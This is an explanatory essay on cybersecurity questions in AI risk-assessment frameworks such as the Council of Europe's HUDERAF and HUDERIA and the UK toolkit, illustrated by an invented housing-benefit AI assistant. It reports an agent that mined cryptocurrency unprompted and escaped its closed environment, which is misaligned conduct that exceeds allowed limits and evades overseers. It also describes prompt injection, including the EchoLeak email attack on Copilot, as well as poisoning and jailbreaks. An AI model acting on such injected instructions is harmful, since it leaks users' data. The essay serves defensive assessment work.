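# Cybersecurity questions in AI risk assessment and their place in safety and security assurance

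## What the security questions are about

An AI risk assessment is a written examination of the harm that an artificial intelligence system could cause. The people responsible for the system write it to help them decide what to change, what to monitor and whether to go ahead. Most assessments are questionnaires about the system's purpose, the data it uses, the people its decisions affect and how those people can object. They usually include a few questions about cybersecurity, such as whether anyone might want to attack the system and whether the team has planned protections and tests. Each of these is a threat screening question, meaning that the answer helps determine whether anyone does further security work.

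The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, provides a well-documented case. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method called HUDERAF to the Council. The paper came from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. HUDERAF combines a screening questionnaire, consultation with affected people, an impact assessment and an assurance case, which is a structured argument that links a goal to claims about the system and each claim to evidence. In November 2024 the Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted a non-binding method named HUDERIA, a name the 2021 proposal had used only for the impact assessment step. Both the 2021 proposal and the Council's HUDERIA documents contain an item headed "Cybersecurity context".

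In the HUDERAF, the project team fills in the screening form itself while it is still planning the project. Team members first summarise what the system will do, in which field, with what data and to whom. They then answer the questions, and simple conditional rules turn the answers into a report. The report gives a provisional risk level and directs the team to particular actions in the impact assessment and particular properties to concentrate on in the assurance case. Answers given before there is a system to test can therefore influence how thoroughly anyone tests it later.

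Other assessments are written for different readers. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, is for both developers and the auditors who check their work. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) surveyed and interviewed public bodies, then published *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) for the public sector as a whole. It is meant for information officers, security officers and senior managers in government departments, and in it NCSC-IE advises any organisation adopting AI to begin with its own assessment.

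Cybersecurity belongs in these forms because an attacker can make a well-designed system harmful. A benefits system that treats everyone fairly in testing still harms a claimant if a criminal reads her file or diverts her rent money. According to NCSC-IE, adopting AI also changes an organisation's exposure because data moves between more systems, attackers have more points of entry, and the system's behaviour can shift after launch as its models change and process new data. Possible attackers include well-funded, skilled state-backed groups, criminals, political activists and the organisation's own staff. Some staff do damage without malice by using unapproved AI tools.

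### A housing-benefit assistant

An invented example helps explain the terms. A city pays housing benefit to 150,000 claimants and uses an AI assistant to process their claims. The assistant reads documents that claimants upload, such as payslips and tenancy agreements, retrieves case records from the city's database, and can approve payments. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. The city bought the model from a supplier and trained it further on past claims.

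Software around the model passes it documents, sends its search requests to the database and sends its approvals to the payment system. Engineers call this arrangement an agent. The software prompts the model, acts on its output, and prompts it again with the result.

The assistant is hard to secure because strangers write part of what it reads, and it can open private files and move money. The caseload is also so large that an attack corrupting one decision in a hundred across all of it would affect 1,500 claimants.

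### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists divide their subject into three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read a piece of information. Integrity means that nobody can change information, or the working of a system, without authority. Availability means that authorised users get access when they need it. For the housing-benefit assistant they come to this:

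| Part of the system | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (past claims) | Outsiders cannot read old case files | Nobody has slipped in false cases or changed the recorded decisions | The city can reach the data when it needs to retrain the model |
| Model | Nobody outside can copy it | The model in use is the one that the city tested | It responds even when many people use it at once |
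| Inputs (uploads, questions) | One claimant cannot see another's payslip | Documents arrive as the claimant sent them, and text inside them does not work as a command | A flood of junk uploads does not block real claims |
| Outputs (summaries, decisions) | A summary reveals nothing from a file that its reader may not open | A decision follows from the case and the rules | Decisions arrive before the rent is due |
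| Connected tools (record search, payments) | A search returns only the records that the user's role permits | Only an authorised instruction can release money | Payments still go out on payday |

NCSC-IE would add some assets that are easy to miss in such a table, including vendors and the passwords and access keys that the system's parts use to authenticate to one another. If someone steals the key that the assistant uses to reach the payment system, every cell in the bottom row is in doubt, however good the model is.

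*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on machine learning by the same properties but uses some terms differently. It uses "privacy" where most security specialists use "confidentiality", and applies the term both to the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that fix its behaviour) and to the exposure of personal data. It also defines integrity more broadly, so that any deliberate interference that makes a model misperform in the way an attacker wants counts as a violation. A doctored scan of a payslip that fools the assistant therefore violates integrity, even though the city's stored files and the model's weights are unchanged and a conventional check for tampering would find nothing wrong with the model.

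### Security, robustness, reliability, accuracy and safety

Leslie and colleagues define security to include all three properties. A secure system keeps the information that constitutes it intact and protects its parts from unauthorised modification. It stays working and accessible to authorised users, and it keeps private information private, even under hostile conditions. They list security as one of five properties under the goal of safety, alongside robustness, reliability, accuracy and sustainability. Sustainability here means keeping a system safe over the long run as its data and surroundings change. Security alone does not make a system safe in the everyday sense of doing people no unacceptable harm, since an assistant that no outsider can tamper with may still refuse valid claims.

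Reliability, in the same proposal, means that a system behaves exactly as its designers intended and anticipated. If its specification contains last year's rent ceiling, an assistant that applies that ceiling to all 150,000 claims is perfectly reliable by this definition, even though it is often wrong. Measuring accuracy, the share of examples for which the model gives the correct output, would reveal the mistake, provided that the test cases carry the right answers. Leslie and colleagues point out that some errors are more serious than others and that a team can give them more weight. A family wrongly refused may lose its home, whereas a wrongful payment costs the city money that it may get back.

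Robustness varies in meaning more than the other words do. For Leslie and colleagues, a robust system keeps working reliably and accurately under harsh conditions, which include an implementer's mistakes as well as an attacker's efforts. Vassilev and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the ability to withstand attacks, and leave ordinary design flaws out of their scope. They also contrast accuracy, which describes average performance, with robustness, which describes performance in the worst case. The two can differ greatly because attackers do not pick their documents at random. Suppose that the assistant misreads 20 of those 1,000 test documents. A fraudster who works out what the 20 have in common can send only documents of that kind, and the assistant will misread close to 100 per cent of them.

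Frameworks draw these boundaries differently. Senior and Taylor's *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments* compares NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework with one from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "secure and resilient" and "valid and reliable". ENISA lists eleven, with separate entries for reliability, resiliency, robustness, safety and security. Poretschkin and colleagues include robustness under reliability and group safety with security. ISO 27005, an international standard that Senior and Taylor follow in their risk software, also differs in method. It covers assets, the threats to each asset and the consequences if a threat occurs, so an assessor who uses it begins by listing things to protect.

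These definitions matter because people sign forms that use the words. The HUDERAF includes sample claims that a team might make about its system, which are illustrative, not exhaustive. In the sample claim for robustness, the team says it validated its model across a wide range of environments. That could be true even if no one had ever attacked the model. The two sample claims for security both concern confidentiality. In one, the team says it worked to limit one kind of data leak. The other describes an independent penetration test, which is an authorised attempt to break in, aimed at keeping sensitive data from untrusted parties. The city could not learn from either claim whether a stranger can alter a decision, although the definition of security a few pages earlier plainly covers that.

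### The kinds of attack

In NIST's current edition, dated March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by stage, distinguishing training, when a model learns from data, from deployment, when people use it.

In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the model learns something false. The attack damages integrity when it changes a few chosen outputs, and availability when it degrades the whole model.

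An adversarial input is a document, image or other input that somebody has altered, often in ways a person would not notice, so that a deployed model misreads it. This is an attack on integrity. Vassilev and colleagues call it evasion and give the example of stop signs that computer vision systems mistook for speed limit signs.

Model inversion is an attack on confidentiality at the deployment stage. The attacker queries a finished model and uses its outputs to infer information about its training data. NCSC-IE describes the attack as reconstructing sensitive training data or inferring attributes of it, but Vassilev and colleagues say it produces typical examples of a class and cannot directly reconstruct the data. They attribute direct reconstruction to other attacks.

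Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker places instructions in text the deployed model will read, and the model follows them against its operator's wishes. The attack is direct when the attacker types the text to the model and indirect when the text sits in a web page, email or file. Both kinds can damage any of the three properties.

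Ordinary software compromise means breaking into the computers, accounts or code around the model, for instance through an unpatched flaw. It can happen at any stage and can damage any property. Vassilev and colleagues leave it to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

A model can reveal information about its training data through its answers even if its developers kept the data confidential throughout training, as Vassilev and colleagues explain. Membership inference, which is closely related to inversion, establishes only whether a particular person's record was in the training data. But everyone in the housing model's training data has claimed benefit, so confirming that someone's record was there reveals that they have claimed it. Attackers may also extract a working copy of the model by querying it, often mainly to help with further attacks.

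How much each attack matters depends on the system. Vassilev and colleagues say poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process. The real cases they describe are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from material the public sent in. If the city retrains its model only on records that staff have checked, poisoning it this way becomes much harder. The supplier's original model is harder to vouch for, since developers collect much of their training text from the public internet, where an attacker with limited funds could control a fraction of some datasets.

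Prompt injection needs no such foothold, because any of the 150,000 claimants can upload a file. NCSC-IE describes EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. An attacker could send a user an email containing instructions for Copilot. When Copilot later retrieved the email to answer a question from the user, it could gather personal information from earlier chats and send it to the attacker's servers, without the user clicking on anything. The housing-benefit assistant is open to the same kind of attack, with the instructions in a payslip instead of an email and case files in place of the chats.

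More ordinary attacks can be just as damaging. NCSC-IE describes a scenario in which a tax authority uses AI agents to sort cases and trigger refunds, and a criminal exploits a flaw in the platform that coordinates them. The agents then bypass the fraud checks, switch off warnings, pay out false refunds at scale and misclassify honest filings, while the criminal copies taxpayers' data through the agents' own connections. The flaw is a familiar kind of software vulnerability, but it gives the criminal wide reach because the agents already hold the permissions. NCSC-IE also warns of a kind of harm that takes less effort to cause. If a language model accepts requests without limit, the service can slow or stop and the bill can climb.

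A team that only goes through a list of machine learning attacks would miss the tax scenario, and a team with a standard IT checklist could easily miss EchoLeak. "We have planned security testing" is therefore a weak answer unless the team also says which attacks the testers will try.

### Attack, misuse and unauthorised action

The risks described so far are attacks on the AI system. Two other risks are often grouped under AI and cybersecurity, and they call for different precautions.

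One is an attacker's harmful use of a system that is working as it should. A fraudster might submit a series of invented claims to the housing-benefit assistant, note which document it reports as missing each time, and learn what a convincing file looks like. This could leave confidentiality, integrity and availability intact. The boundary is less clear when someone gets around the developer's restrictions to reach a forbidden use. The usual example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce what its developer tried to block. Vassilev and colleagues put such attacks in a separate category, misuse enablement, alongside the three properties.

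The other risk is that an AI system takes actions nobody authorised, even without an attacker. The more tools it has, the more such actions it can take. NCSC-IE cites a 2025 report from the developers of the Agentic Learning Ecosystem, a platform for training AI agents. One of their agents began mining cryptocurrency unprompted, using insecure connections to get out of its closed environment, and was discovered through unusual network traffic. This is a single case, reported by the developers themselves, and it happened in development, so it doesn't show how often a deployed system would do anything similar. It does show that this risk is separate from the risk of attack. In the city, the equivalent would be an assistant that starts approving claims it should have passed to a caseworker. Asking who might want to attack the city would not reveal that risk.

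Some precautions help against both attacks and the system's own errors. One is to avoid what NCSC-IE calls excessive agency, where a system has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires. If the assistant cannot release a payment without a caseworker's approval, the caseworker has a chance to stop a wrong payment, whether it results from an instruction hidden in a payslip or from the assistant's own error. Most threat screening questions nevertheless deal almost only with attacks on the system. Those in the HUDERAF, for example, concern likely attackers and planned safeguards and tests.

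A team that keeps the three risks apart still has to decide how much security work its system needs, and there are four competing views on how to decide. The screening step of the HUDERAF bases the decision on the team's answers about context, so a system with likely attackers gets more attention than one without. Supporters of a common baseline want every system in scope to meet the same minimum requirements, regardless of its team's answers. Advocates of threat analysis want the team to study its system part by part to identify possible attackers and the routes open to them. Those who favour an assurance case think the team has done enough only when it can argue from evidence to a stated security claim and let other people challenge the argument.

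## Screening by context: a few questions decide what needs assurance

Security work takes a lot of specialist time, and many AI systems offer attackers little. Suppose a city runs 40 systems, from a tool that sorts photographs of potholes to the housing-benefit assistant, and a thorough study of the threats to one system takes a specialist 20 working days. Studying all 40 would take 800 days. If the city instead spends half a day on a questionnaire for each system, and the answers single out ten for the full study, the work takes 220 days. The figures are invented, but any organisation with more systems than security staff faces this choice, and time spent studying the pothole sorter is not available for the assistant. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) likewise justifies sorting systems early on the grounds that the full method should not burden teams whose systems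 pose little risk.

Timing matters as much as cost. While the city is still planning, it can write one line in the specification to say that the assistant will never release money by itself. After launch, the same decision means rebuilding the link to the payment system and finding caseworkers to approve the claims. According to the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), a team has the best chance of dealing with a risk if it identifies the risk at the outset.

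The people involved at that stage are often managers, lawyers and caseworkers, who can answer questions about context from what they already know. They may have no idea whether a model is open to data poisoning, but they know that the assistant handles rent money and that criminals might try to steal it. Questions about context also stay relevant when the technology changes. For example, who would gain from corrupting a benefits system doesn't depend on which model the city buys. Leslie and colleagues kept their form as "algorithm neutral" as they could by asking more about a system's setting than its technical details.

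The form's designers took the idea of a risk factor from medicine and public health. A high blood pressure reading gives a doctor a reason to look further, but it isn't a diagnosis. Similarly, an answer on the form marks a condition associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not it causes the harm. The comparison is a little generous to the form, because doctors can usually cite figures linking a risk factor to an illness, whereas the form's designers used their judgement to weight each cybersecurity answer.

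There is some evidence that simple questions bring problems to light. Burnham, in *This new framework helps companies build secure AI systems*, describes ten questions for technical executives, which Pearlson and Novaes Neto of the MIT Sloan business school condensed from hundreds of technical considerations. Executives at C6 Bank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 30 million customers, worked through all ten. They identified 19 design considerations that they thought critical, and the bank went on to separate its experimental AI from the systems that customers use. But Novaes Neto, who helped design the framework, is also chief technology officer of the bank, which was the only company in the trial. Burnham does not compare the results with what the bank's ordinary reviews would have found. The trial suggests that early questions can start useful work in a technically strong company,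 but it is weak evidence that they would do so in a housing department.

### Three questions about attackers, safeguards and tests

In the first section of the HUDERAF's screening form, Leslie and colleagues devote three of the 71 questions (numbers 18 to 20) to cybersecurity.

In Question 18, the team says whether malicious parties could have a motive or opportunity to hack or corrupt the system for money, political ends or some other benefit. The team can answer yes, no, unsure or not applicable. A yes counts as a moderate risk factor, and a no produces no message.

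In Question 19, the team says whether it will have sufficient and openly reported processes, throughout the project's life, to keep its safeguards in proportion to threats such as hacking, adversarial attack, data poisoning and model inversion. In Question 20, it says whether it will stress test the system for cybersecurity weaknesses. For both, the team can answer that it has plans in place, that it had not considered the matter but may act, that it had not considered it and probably won't act, or that it has no such plans. It can also answer "unsure" or "not applicable". Of the first four answers, only having plans in place avoids a flag, so a team that may act is flagged the same way as one with no plans. Failing to plan proportionate safeguards is a major risk factor, and failing to plan stress tests is a moderate one.

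In the proposal, a major factor indicates significant risks that the team could still reduce to a tolerable level, and a moderate factor indicates risks that it could reduce until they are broadly acceptable. A prohibitive factor, such as the lack of a legal basis, means the team should stop. No answer about cybersecurity is rated prohibitive. A team could report that criminals have every reason to attack, that it plans no safeguards and that it will run no tests, and it would receive one major flag and two moderate ones but would not be told to stop.

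On paper, "unsure" has a stronger effect than any of those answers. A team that chooses it must take no further steps in the project until it has settled the point, with help from experts and affected people where appropriate, and must then revise the form. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it gives a hurried team a reason to answer "no" to question 18 when it is unsure, because "no" lets the project continue at once.

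All three flags are labelled "modifiable". Leslie and colleagues use this word for risk factors that arise from how people build and use a system, which the team can therefore control. Their other label, "circumstantial", is for factors that come from outside, such as the sector in which the system will work. "Modifiable" fits questions 19 and 20 well, since a team can always decide to plan a test. It fits question 18 less well because the city can't stop criminals wanting money, though it can reduce their opportunity by removing the assistant's power to pay. The label is good advice if read that way, but the form has no explanation of it.

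A flag from any of the three questions points the team to the part of the assurance case that deals with security and robustness. None of them prompts action in the impact assessment, where the entry for each is "No trigger message". By contrast, Question 1 concerns systems with an essential function in a high-impact sector, and a yes directs the team to concentrate on preventing harm in the impact assessment as well as on safety in the assurance case. This matters because the team meets the people the system affects during the impact assessment. Claimants could tell the city what happens to a family whose rent goes missing for six weeks, but a flag about attackers gives the city no reason to ask them.

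Suppose the city answers the questions about its housing-benefit assistant. It says yes to question 18 because the assistant moves money, and this raises a flag. It has plans for safeguards, so question 19 raises no flag. It had not thought about stress testing but may do some, so question 20 raises another. The report lists both flags as moderate and directs the team to security and robustness, but neither flag mentions forged payslips, hidden instructions or the payment system. The team learns that security deserves attention in the assurance case, but has to work out for itself what to look for.

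If the city had answered no, yes and yes, the cybersecurity questions would have raised no flags. Question 1 would still have flagged the assistant for security, robustness and reliability, because it covers public-sector systems. This kind of overlap in the form gives a team some protection against one wrong answer. A less prominent system, such as an office tool with access to the payroll, would have less of this protection.

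By answering yes to Question 19, the team also confirms four things at once: that its processes are sufficient, that it will report them openly, that they will last for the project's whole life and that its safeguards will match the threats. A yes is best read as a promise, because the form comes before any study of the threats and nobody can yet judge whether the safeguards will match them.

### A risk index that leaves the cybersecurity answers out

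The second section of the form moves from risk factors to harms. It has forty prompts, each describing a way in which the system could damage human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For each harm that might apply, the team estimates how likely it is and how grave it could be at worst. The form then adds a score for the number of people affected, which it takes from question 10 in the first section:

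Risk index = gravity + people affected + likelihood

The possible scores are:

| Gravity of the harm | People affected | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1: moderate or minor | 0.5: up to 10,000 | 1: unlikely |
| 2: serious, with temporary damage to dignity, autonomy or integrity | 1: 10,001 to 100,000 | 2: possible |
| 3: critical, with significant and enduring damage | 1.5: 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 3: likely |
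| 4: catastrophic, such as loss of life or irreversible injury | 2: more than 1,000,000 | 4: very likely |

The total runs from 2.5 to 10. A total of up to 5 is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. The highest index among all the harms determines the general recommendation for the project.

One of the prompts covers social and economic rights, including the right to social security. Suppose rent payments go astray and claimants fall into arrears until the city repays them. The damage is serious but temporary, which scores 2, and the city has 150,000 claimants, which scores 1.5. An assessor who thinks only of ordinary errors might call the harm possible, which scores 2. The index is then 2 + 1.5 + 2 = 5.5, a moderate risk. A colleague who remembers that criminals would like to redirect the money might call the harm likely, which scores 3 and raises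 the index to 2 + 1.5 + 3 = 6.5, a high risk.

That one step changes the recommendation. At moderate risk, the city may take a more targeted approach to particular risks if it has consulted experts and affected people about doing so. At high risk, Leslie and colleagues recommend full diligence and comprehensive engagement, in which the city works with claimants as partners or gives them a say in decisions. A one-level increase in likelihood moves the harm into a higher band in 30 of the 48 score combinations where such an increase is possible.

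This sum leaves out the answers to questions 18 to 20. The only answer it uses from the first section is the number of people affected. A team that reported eager attackers and no safeguards therefore gets the same index as a team that reported the opposite, unless an assessor remembers the earlier answers and adjusts the likelihood by hand. The prompts give little help with this. Several of those about democracy mention "use or misuse" of the system, but the prompt about social and economic rights mentions only its deployment. Leslie and colleagues considered building the index from the risk factors in the first section, and they say in their notes to the Council's working group that this may still be an attractive option if the chosen method proves unsuitable.

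They add the scores, rather than multiplying the probability of an event by its harm as a textbook would, because they take the categories to be roughly logarithmic. On a logarithmic scale, each extra point multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, for example ten times as many people. Adding the logarithms of two quantities gives the logarithm of their product, so adding the scores can replace the textbook multiplication.

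The weights show that the index can't be a literal calculation of expected harm. Each tenfold rise in the number of people adds half a point, so a full point stands for a hundredfold rise. If the whole index measured expected harm on one scale, each step in likelihood would also have to be a hundredfold rise, and the three steps from "unlikely" to "very likely" would multiply the probability by a million, which is not how people use those words. Leslie and colleagues deliberately halved the weight of the number of people because they regard it as a supplement to gravity and likelihood, which they consider essential. They also reject reducing human rights to a cost-benefit sum. The index expresses a set of priorities as arithmetic, and it is reasonable to use it that way as long as nobody treats a score such as 6.5 as a measurement.

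Even the formula's designers make a mistake when they apply it. They rate a likely, serious harm to at most 10,000 people as high risk, but the formula gives 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate.

### Why risk matrices mislead, and why attackers make it worse

A risk matrix is a table that turns a level of severity and a level of likelihood into a rating. Engineers and managers have used them for decades. The best-known criticism of them is Tony Cox's paper "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008), which Leslie and colleagues cite. Cox argued that a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. The inputs also depend on personal judgement, so two people with the same facts can reach different ratings.

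The second fault is easy to see in the UK toolkit because CDDO attaches percentages and sums of money to its levels. A team scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A loss of £40,000 with a 90 per cent chance of happening has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 2, so it scores 10. A loss of £5 million with a 4 per cent chance has a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5, so it scores 5. The expected loss is £36,000 in the first case and £200,000 in the second, so a department that worked down its list by score would deal with the smaller problem first.

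The HUDERAF index has no percentages to check against, but it is coarse in the same way. A benefits system with 150,000 claimants gets the same score for people affected as one with 950,000. The example of the two colleagues also shows how much the result depends on who fills in the form.

It is also hard to estimate how likely an attack is, whereas a team can count ordinary faults. CDDO suggests looking at how reliably the service has run, how often users have made mistakes, how often bugs have appeared and how accurate the model was in development, and also asking specialists. A city could learn from such records how often its assistant misreads a scanned payslip, but not how often somebody will forge one, because criminals decide that for themselves, partly in response to what the city does. If the city protects its payments well, they may go after the case files instead, which makes one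 harm less likely and another more likely. A form that scores each harm separately will not show this connection.

The likelihood can also change overnight. If someone publishes a payslip template that fools the assistant, an attack that was "possible" may become "very likely", raising the index from 5.5 to 7.5 even though nothing in the city has changed.

A single score for likelihood also combines things that call for different responses. An attack succeeds only if somebody tries it and the defences fail. Suppose one system has a 90 per cent chance of being attacked in a given year and a 5 per cent chance that the attack gets through, while another has a 5 per cent chance of being attacked and a 90 per cent chance that the attack gets through. Both come to 4.5 per cent, and an assessor could fairly call both "unlikely". The first system has good defences that the city must maintain. The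 second has almost none, and is safe only until someone notices it. Question 18 is about whether anyone would try, and questions 19 and 20 are about whether the attempt would fail, so an assessor could use the answers to tell these cases apart, but the index omits them.

Leslie and colleagues respond to the general criticism of matrices in a footnote. They say they considered it when designing the index, and that they tested and adjusted the spread of results to err on the side of caution. Their main defence is that the scores are provisional. Affected people will review them, and the impact assessment will go over the harms again, this time ranking them chiefly by severity, with probability at most a secondary concern. If an assessor calls a harm unlikely and its index is still moderate or high, the team should also have experts and affected people confirm the low likelihood.

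This is a fair defence of a rough first estimate, but it is incomplete because the index helps decide how thorough the later review will be. A team that underestimates its attackers gets a lower score, and with it a recommendation to engage less intensively with the people who might have corrected the mistake. The experts consulted also need to know how attackers behave, which the proposal's general call for "expert and stakeholder consultation" does not ensure. Treating the scores as provisional therefore protects better against overestimates, which a later review will probably catch, than against a missed attacker.

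### What the Council of Europe kept and what it dropped

The Turing researchers delivered their proposal in September 2021. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, approved the HUDERIA Methodology in February 2025, three months after the Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted it. The cybersecurity item is in a companion document, the HUDERIA Model, which provides questions and examples for the first stage of the assessment. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted that part in November 2025, and the ministers approved it on 25 February 2026.

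One item, B.4.1, now replaces questions 18 to 20. The team first considers "what motivations and opportunities" the system presents for malicious actors to breach, corrupt or misuse it. They then consider the risks from attempts to compromise its safety, security and robustness, such as adversarial attacks, data poisoning, model inversion and data breaches. Finally, they consider what such exploitation could mean for the human rights of the people affected, for democracy or for the rule of law.

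This question is better than the 2021 version, which a team could answer with a tick. Answering "what motivations" takes a sentence or two, and a team that writes "none" about a system that pays out rent money will look careless. Unlike the old flags, the new item also requires the team to connect the criminal who wants the money to the claimant who loses it. It covers misuse as well as attack, and a separate item, C.6.1, covers malfunction and malicious application once the system is in use.

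In doing this, the Council of Europe lost the cybersecurity item's questions about planned safeguards and stress tests. Part of their content survives in B.6.3, which treats missing or inadequate evaluation, verification and validation of the model as a risk factor in itself and mentions independent expert evaluation. But B.6.3 covers testing in general, so a team could satisfy it with thorough accuracy tests and no attempted attack. According to the introduction to the resources on deployment, they include examples about the measures taken to ensure overall security, but none of the seven groups of questions that follow is about such measures.

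Answers also no longer trigger flags automatically, as they did in the 2021 form. The team's written answer now informs a step that the Council calls triage, in which those responsible decide how much further assessment the system needs. They consider the scale (called gravity in the proposal), scope, reversibility and probability of each possible harm. The Council lets them choose how to combine these, whether by a formula, a matrix, a set of rules or plain judgement. The method is voluntary, and the resources set no minimum standards.

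Some of Cox's criticism no longer applies, because there is no longer an official matrix. A public authority can still design its own, though, and probability is still among the variables, so somebody still has to estimate how likely an attack is. Considering reversibility early helps with security questions, whereas the 2021 index left it for the later impact assessment. A city can repay a stolen rent payment, but if an attacker learns the new address of a woman who has fled a violent partner, nothing can make that address secret again. An index based on gravity, the number of people affected and likelihood could easily rank the theft of the payments higher because it has more victims.

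Triage also includes "zero questions" about whether to build the system at all. The team weighs the benefits against the risks, including misuse, and considers whether existing methods would do the job better. In principle, a bad answer about attackers can therefore contribute to a decision not to go ahead, which no answer to questions 18 to 20 could do by itself. Whether it does so in practice depends entirely on the team's judgment.

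### A mitigation plan where the assurance case stood

The Council of Europe kept the proposal's first three parts in outline, as context-based risk analysis, consultation, and a risk and impact assessment. It replaced the fourth part, the assurance case, with a mitigation plan, which the proposal had included as a product of the impact assessment.

To draw up the plan, a team first looks for ways to avoid the harms it has identified. If it can't avoid a harm, it tries to reduce it, then to restore the people affected to their earlier position, and as a last resort to compensate them. The plan sets out the measures, who is responsible for each, and how the organisation will monitor the results. For the housing-benefit assistant, one measure might be that a caseworker must approve any change to the bank account that receives the rent. The head of benefits would be responsible for it, and the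 city would review it every six months.

That is useful to record, but the record would be just as complete if the assistant could bypass the caseworker and send the change straight to the payment system. A plan records what people intend to do about a risk, whereas an assurance case has to give evidence that what they did was enough. The 2021 proposal linked suspicion to a requirement for evidence, though weakly, because a yes to question 18 pointed the team to security and robustness in a document where it would have to make claims about those properties and support them. Under the adopted text, a worry about attackers leads to a measure and to monitoring. A careful team can still test the measure and write up the results, and B.6.3 gives it a reason to, but the Methodology doesn't require an argument connecting the results to a claim that the system is secure.

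The Council may have had good reasons for not requiring an assurance case. It intends the method to work alongside other frameworks, including those of NIST and the EU, and governments can adopt as much or as little of it as they like. A compulsory assurance case would have made that harder. Item A.2.1 leaves legal duties on cybersecurity to the rules that impose them. A team can cite an existing security assessment or certificate to support its HUDERIA analysis, but not to replace it, and the method relies on others to require that evidence.

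### How other forms handle the same questions

Other organisations have connected questions to consequences differently. CDDO gives UK departments a bank of questions under nine headings, including security. RAND, an American research organisation, has an interactive tool. In *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) present it as a practical aid that does not replace compliance frameworks or expert advice.

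| Form | What it asks about security | Who answers | What an answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUDERAF, by Leslie and colleagues | Whether attackers have a motive or opportunity, and whether the team plans proportionate safeguards and stress tests | The project team | A flag directs the assurance case to security and robustness |
| HUDERIA, by the Council of Europe | What motives and opportunities attackers have, what they could compromise, and what that would mean for people's rights | A team with technical and non-technical members, as appropriate | The answer informs triage and the mitigation plan, with no fixed effect |
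| UK toolkit, by CDDO | Sixteen entries, including who the new threat actors are, whether the data come from trusted sources and whether testing for vulnerabilities is adequate | A multi-disciplinary team that includes security staff | The team scores each risk and compares it with the department's appetite for risk |
| RAND tool, by Hodgson and colleagues | Questions about the user's own system | Developers, security experts and policy professionals | The tool recommends particular security controls |
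| MIT Sloan questions, as described by Burnham | Ten broad questions, including which controls to use and which measures of security to track | Technical executives and their teams | Executives may change the design, the budget or the governance |

The UK questions are the most specific. One is whether the team tracks its datasets with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. A housing manager could not answer that, but CDDO expects the team to include security staff. Several questions refer to sections of the Cyber Assessment Framework, an existing scheme for checking an organisation's cybersecurity. A department can reuse evidence it has collected for that scheme when it assesses its AI system. For example, it can support its answer about threat actors with an existing document, which is stronger evidence than a ticked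 box.

The UK answers have looser consequences. The department's leaders decide in advance how much risk they will accept, on a scale from "averse" to "eager", and the board approves the decision. An averse department tolerates no risk from data poisoning, leakage or prompt injection. An eager one will accept security risks to support its work, with security measures in place. Two departments could therefore find the same weakness, give it the same score and act differently while both following the toolkit. A department can accept a risk within its limit. If the risk is above the limit, the department can avoid it, reduce it or pass it to a third party, such as a supplier.

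The claimants have no part in setting that limit, and the impact scale doesn't reflect their position well. A cost to the citizen of £1,000 to £5,000 counts as minor, the second-lowest of five levels. If that figure is per person, a claimant's loss of £1,200 in rent counts as minor, although she may be facing eviction. Loss of privacy is on a separate list of effects that are hard to quantify, and the team has to agree scores for those with experts and the people concerned. The Council of Europe's approach is better here, because it starts from what happens to the person.

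Hodgson and colleagues go further than the others in turning answers into security work. Their tool responds with advice on controls for the system in question, which helps a team get from "security and robustness" to a list of measures. The advice can still only be as good as the answers, and recommending a control doesn't show that it works.

All five forms give a system's security more attention when someone notices a reason to worry, and a mistaken "no" does the most harm when no one else is checking the system. In the HUDERAF, answering "no" to question 18 produces no message. Under HUDERIA, a team that finds the likely impacts insignificant can stop after triage. Sector rules will probably still require some security work if the system is in a bank or a power company, and item A.2.1 leaves those rules in force. A small public body with an inexpensive AI tool may have no such rules,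 and then a wrong answer on the form can mean that no one does any security work.

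## Common security requirements for every system

A common baseline gives every system basic protection, even if a wrong answer on the screening form means that a system misses out on extra attention. Suppose the city screens its 40 AI systems, picks ten for a full study and wrongly clears three of the other 30. With screening alone, those three may go live without any security work, whereas a baseline would still ensure that each has a log of its actions and only the access it needs.

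Questions about motive also work badly for systems that attackers want only as a way in. Attackers gain little by corrupting a tool that sorts photographs of potholes, but if the tool logs in to a file store that also holds benefit records, a thief has a good reason to break into it. The road engineers who fill in the form may not know what else is in the store. Attackers use ordinary IT systems in the same way. In 2013 criminals stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. According to a 2014 report by staff of the US Senate's commerce committee, they appear to have got in with credentials stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor, a firm that few people would have expected card thieves to target.

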